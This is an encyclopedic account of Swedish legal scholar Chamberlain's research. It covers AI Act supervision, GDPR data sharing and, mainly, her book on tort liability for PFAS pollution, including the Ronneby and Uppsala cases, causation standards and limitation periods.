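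According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the Swedish government inquiry SOU 2025:101 proposed the Post and Telecom Authority as the main market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The data protection authority and the financial supervisor would share responsibility for high-risk systems. MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government proposed an extra SEK 1 million for the data protection authority, citing its new duties under the Act. The money, enough for roughly one more lawyer, would help cover duties that include oversight of AI in law enforcement.

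The choice of supervisor also matters to claimants seeking compensation. If the data protection authority has found that a company broke the GDPR, they have strong evidence of an infringement for a claim under Article 82. A decision that the company broke the AI Act helps them only if they have another legal basis for a claim.

### Data sharing and privacy outside the GDPR

*Europarättslig tidskrift* published Chamberlain's *Datadelning enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, a 62-page overview of data sharing under the GDPR, in two parts in May and September 2023. The subject was timely because the EU adopted the Data Governance Act in 2022 and the Data Act in 2023, both meant to get more data into circulation.

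Under the GDPR, an organisation can share personal data only if it has a legal basis for doing so, and the recipient needs a legal basis for using them. The new purpose must normally be compatible with the one for which the organisation collected the data. For example, a gym that records visits to manage its memberships can't simply send the list to a health insurer.

This rule resembles contextual integrity, the theory Chamberlain used in her thesis, because both tie information to the setting it came from. But the GDPR starts with the organisation's stated purpose, while contextual integrity starts with the norms people actually share. If the gym had asked new members to agree to the transfer on a separate form, it might have a legal basis, but many of them would still be surprised to learn where the list went.

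In January 2024 Chamberlain published the chapter "Data protection beyond data protection regulation" in *Dataskyddet 50 år*, a book marking the fiftieth anniversary of data protection in Sweden. The chapter's title recalls the scattered privacy protection she described in her thesis.

A decision by the Parliamentary Ombudsman, which she wrote about in February 2023, is an example of such protection. The police had used force to photograph a man's motorcycle vest and driving licence with no legal basis. The Ombudsman found that they had violated his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention. An ombudsman can criticise the police but can't award damages, so the man would have to seek compensation under the Tort Liability Act's rule on violations of the Convention.

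## Return to general tort law and the book on PFAS damages, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Chamberlain had finished her postdoctoral project on AI in finance and was a senior lecturer at the Department of Business Studies. That year she won the Stig Strömholm Prize for her thesis and the research that followed it, according to Uppsala University. The university has awarded the prize since 2023 to an early-career scholar in the Nordic region for promoting "law as a cultural expression".

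She told the university that she planned to start her next project, on damages for PFAS pollution, that autumn, and that risk would be a central theme, as in her work on AI.

She later returned to the Department of Law. Uppsala University's *Tort and Insurance Law* lists her as one of three tort researchers there, with Håkan Andersson and Sandra Friberg. It is unclear when she moved, but by January 2026 she held the post and was also a docent. She probably received that title around 2024, when the university's notice of lectures by new associate professors covered her work.

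### The PFAS project and *Föroreningsskador*

PFAS are a large group of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that repel water, grease and dirt. Manufacturers use them in frying pans, outdoor clothing, cosmetics and firefighting foam. Studies of people have linked high levels to raised cholesterol, weaker immune function in children and a modest increase in kidney and testicular cancer, but nobody can predict which exposed people will fall ill. Carlsson (2025), in *Personal Injury*, notes that Swedish litigation has so far concerned emissions from the armed forces.

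Such pollution is hard to address through tort law because the emissions may have happened decades ago, often from several polluters, and the harm may appear slowly. Chamberlain set out to map the unclear points and look for solutions. Uppsala University's *Tort law challenges in the case of environmental damage* lists the Swedish Energy Agency as the project's funder in its details but the Ragnar Söderberg Foundation in its description. The university's press release on the resulting book also names the foundation.

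The 170-page book *Föroreningsskador* ("Pollution damage") came out in December 2025 from the legal publisher Norstedts Juridik. Chamberlain analyses the legislation and several ongoing cases. One of her complaints is that claimants have to go to different courts depending on which law they use. General courts handle the Tort Liability Act and the Product Liability Act, while land and environment courts handle the Environmental Code and the act on public water services. Residents with PFAS in their blood and a water company that has to pay for new filters could therefore end up in different courts, even if the same foam caused the contamination.

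### Ronneby and the meaning of personal injury

In 2013 drinking water from the Brantafors waterworks in Ronneby, in southern Sweden, turned out to contain very high levels of PFAS. The Armed Forces had used PFAS foam in fire drills at a nearby air base since the mid-1980s, and the chemicals had spread through the groundwater. According to Engstrand (2026), in *JK*, 154 residents sued the municipal water company in 2016. They relied on the Product Liability Act, which did not require them to prove negligence. The Supreme Court accepted in 2018 that tap water is a product.

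The company agreed that the water was defective and had caused the high PFAS levels in the residents' blood, but disputed that those levels were a personal injury. The district court found that they were, and the court of appeal found that they were not. On 5 December 2023 the Swedish Supreme Court (2023) sided with the residents in the judgment known as NJA 2023 p. 916. In 2014 and 2015 their blood had contained about 600 nanograms of PFAS per millilitre on average, with a lowest value of 91, compared with a normal level of at most 10.

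The majority started from the traditional rule that a personal injury requires a bodily change that is objectively a deterioration and is considerable. In its view, a higher risk of future illness is not an injury. If it were, courts would have to rethink damage, causation and evidence in terms of probabilities, which the majority thought was mainly a job for the legislature. It nevertheless held that PFAS levels this high were themselves a considerable physical deterioration.

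Justice Anders Perklev dissented. In his view, high PFAS levels are a change in the body, but the body has not yet deteriorated if their only bad effect is a greater risk of illness. Treating the levels as an injury then comes close to compensating people for the risk itself. The objection is serious because the majority did not identify any organ or bodily function that had become worse in each resident.

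Swedish law compensates the consequences of an injury, such as medical costs, lost income and suffering, and not the injury itself. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the residents had suffered any such consequences or how much they should receive. A resident who is still healthy may therefore have little to claim for, even with an injury in the legal sense.

Carlsson, an associate professor at Stockholm University, expects that courts will have to clarify the wider concept of injury. She recommends restraint, because an unclear concept could lead to many lawsuits and because most people who fall ill get no damages from anyone. She also sees an argument in the residents' favor, which is that tort law should give users of dangerous chemicals a reason to be careful, especially when legislators do nothing.

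### Damages for violations of rights

Because PFAS harm is hard to place in the usual categories of personal injury, Chamberlain proposes damages for violations of rights as an alternative. Under the Tort Liability Act's rule on the European Convention, the violation itself can be the basis for compensation, so a claimant might not need a diagnosis. The idea resembles the "positive" approach in her thesis. However, the rule covers only the state and municipalities, so it wouldn't help people whose water a private factory had polluted.

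The Ronneby residents tried this route in October 2024, when they asked the Chancellor of Justice for SEK 100,000 each, arguing that the Armed Forces had violated their Convention rights. The Chancellor rejected the claims the following month because the limitation period for bringing them had run out.

The residents renewed their claims, citing letters they had sent to the defence minister and the Armed Forces in January and April 2024, which they said had interrupted the limitation period. They now wanted SEK 200,000 each for immaterial harm and personal injury. They also argued that time should run only from the Supreme Court's judgment in 2023, when they learned that their injuries could entitle them to compensation. In July 2026 Engstrand reported that the Chancellor had rejected the claims again. The Chancellor found that the letters had partly preserved the claim for personal injury,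 but not the one for immaterial harm, and that the state did not have to pay in any case.

This is a setback for Chamberlain's proposal, which she had described as "now being tested" by the residents. The Chancellor is not a court, though, and the residents can still sue the state. The state may also have to pay indirectly, because the water company's insurer has demanded that the Armed Forces reimburse any compensation it pays the residents.

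### Uppsala and the proof of causation

In Uppsala the claimant was a water company, Uppsala Vatten. In 2012 it discovered PFAS in its wells in Stadsträdgården, a city park, and traced the pollution to Ärna, a military airfield several kilometres away. It sued the Armed Forces under Chapter 32 of the Environmental Code, which imposes strict liability for certain kinds of damage that an activity on one property causes in its surroundings, even if the activity was lawful.

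The company lost in 2021 because the first court was not convinced that the PFAS in the wells came from Ärna. On 9 April 2024 the Land and Environment Court of Appeal, Mark- och miljööverdomstolen (2024), reversed the judgment and ordered the Armed Forces to pay SEK 37.2 million, plus interest, for a new carbon filter, running costs, sampling and investigations. The Supreme Court refused leave to appeal on 1 April 2025, as Carlsson notes, which made the judgment final.

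The Armed Forces still told Swedish radio that it was not clear they were the source. When asked about this in parliament, Defence Minister Jonson (2025) replied in *Svar på fråga 2024/25:996 av Katarina Luhr (MP)* that liability was a matter for the authority and the courts.

Chamberlain regards causation as a major difficulty in nearly all pollution cases, and the evidence here shows why. The company's experts modelled how groundwater carried PFAS from the airfield and concluded that the airfield was the source of at least 90 nanograms per litre in the wells. The Armed Forces' model gave a contribution of no more than 0.3 nanograms per litre, but the appeal court found that model too simplified for the purpose.

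Two sampling pipes about a kilometre before the wells showed only 15 and 23 nanograms per litre, while the wells had 140 to 275. The Armed Forces concluded that another polluter had to be involved. The company answered that the pipes stood at the edge of the plume, and a sample from the plume's predicted centre supported this. The Armed Forces also pointed to an industrial site where people had used a different foam, but one of that foam's typical ingredients turned up in only 5 of 451 samples.

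A claimant under Chapter 32 must show that the causal link is *övervägande sannolikt*, which Chamberlain's university translates as "most probable". The claimant's explanation must be probable in itself and clearly more probable than the defendant's. According to a legal commentary that the appeal court cites, it must also be more probable than all the defendant's explanations together. For example, if there is a 40% chance that the pollution came from an airfield and a 20% chance for each of three factories, a claimant who blames the airfield loses, because the factories together have a 60% chance of being the source.

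Chamberlain says the standard may need adjusting and points out that the other Nordic countries require only that the link be "probable". She adds that lawyers have to assess complex dispersion models without the relevant expertise. This is less of a concern in the environmental courts, where technical judges also sit; one of the four judges in the Uppsala appeal was a technical judge. It is more pressing in the general courts, which would have to decide whether PFAS had caused a particular Ronneby resident's cancer, something no court has yet done.

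A lower standard might not help that resident much. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 in 1,000 people normally get a disease and that PFAS raises the number to 13. Only 3 of the 13 cases, or 23%, are then due to PFAS, and nobody can tell which three. A patient would probably fail even if she only had to show that the link was "probable". The proposal is more useful to a water company that has one main suspect and incomplete measurements, but it would also make more defendants pay for pollution they did not cause.

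### Time limits for continuing pollution

A claim for damages normally expires ten years after the harmful act, even if the harm appears later. The Armed Forces argued that any foam use that could have contributed to the damage in Uppsala had ended more than ten years before the company made its claim in March 2018.

Chamberlain wants courts to consider the purposes of environmental law and treat pollution as an ongoing disturbance, so that claims do not expire while it lasts. The appeal court had reached this result in Uppsala well before her book appeared. It reasoned that Chapter 32 ties compensation to disturbances, such as polluted ground or groundwater, rather than to the act that caused them. Since the ground at Ärna was still polluted, the ten-year limitation period had not begun.

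The court acknowledged that the law was unclear, that there was no reported precedent and that one scholar considered this reasoning incompatible with the Limitation Act. The practical objection is that PFAS break down so slowly that the limitation period may effectively never start. Environmental lawyers at the law firm Lindahl warn in *The Swedish Armed Forces appeals the Land and Environment Court of Appeal's PFAS judgement* of very long liability periods and major economic uncertainty for polluters. But under the alternative, a water company could lose its claim before anyone had tested the water.

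The same reasoning has not helped the Ronneby residents. They still had PFAS in their blood long after they stopped getting the contaminated water in October 2014, but the Chancellor applied the general principles on limitation and did not examine events after that month. Their claims against the state also did not rest on the disturbance rules in Chapter 32 of the Environmental Code. Chamberlain's approach will protect people who claim under other laws only if courts extend it beyond the Code or legislators write it into those laws.

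### Damages for future costs

Uppsala Vatten also sought compensation for future costs, either as SEK 4 million a year, adjusted for inflation, or as a single payment of about SEK 215 million. The Environmental Code allows compensation for future property damage if the amount can suitably be estimated in advance. The appeal court refused the claim because new treatment methods were developing quickly, their costs were unknown and the pollution itself could change. The company could instead bring new claims as its costs arose.

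Chamberlain argues that courts should use the rule in PFAS cases because repeated lawsuits waste the parties' and the courts' resources. The Uppsala figures partly support her. The Armed Forces had to pay SEK 7.7 million towards the company's legal costs, about a fifth of the damages. Most of the costs concerned whether there was any liability, so later lawsuits should be cheaper if the Armed Forces stop disputing that they were the source.

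The court's doubts are convincing for the single payment, which equals almost 54 years of the annual sum, because the company would have received far too much if it closed the wells after ten years. The doubts are less convincing for annual payments, because the Code lets courts adjust these when circumstances change. The court mentioned this possibility but did not explain why it was insufficient. Annual payments would also give the polluter some of the predictability that Lindahl finds lacking, since it would know roughly how much to budget.

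Chamberlain expects more PFAS cases. In September 2026, the municipality of Halmstad and its water company demanded SEK 143 million from the Armed Forces for PFAS pollution of some of the municipality's largest water sources, according to Johansson's *Halmstad kommun kräver miljoner av försvaret för PFAS-förorening* (2026). Ålandstidningen's *Försvaret krävs på miljoner för förorenat vatten* (2026) gives the sum as SEK 146 million.

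### Other work

Chamberlain is also writing about tort law outside the environmental field. The Stockholm University profile of Mårten Schultz, a professor of private law, lists *Tort law and illegality*, a book by Schultz and Chamberlain for Hart Publishing. In October 2026, the profile still described the book as forthcoming. In English tort law, "illegality" usually concerns whether people can claim damages for harm they suffered while breaking the law.

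Her latest known publication on AI is the 2025 chapter with Kotsios on risk and trust. No later public statement by her on the subject is known.
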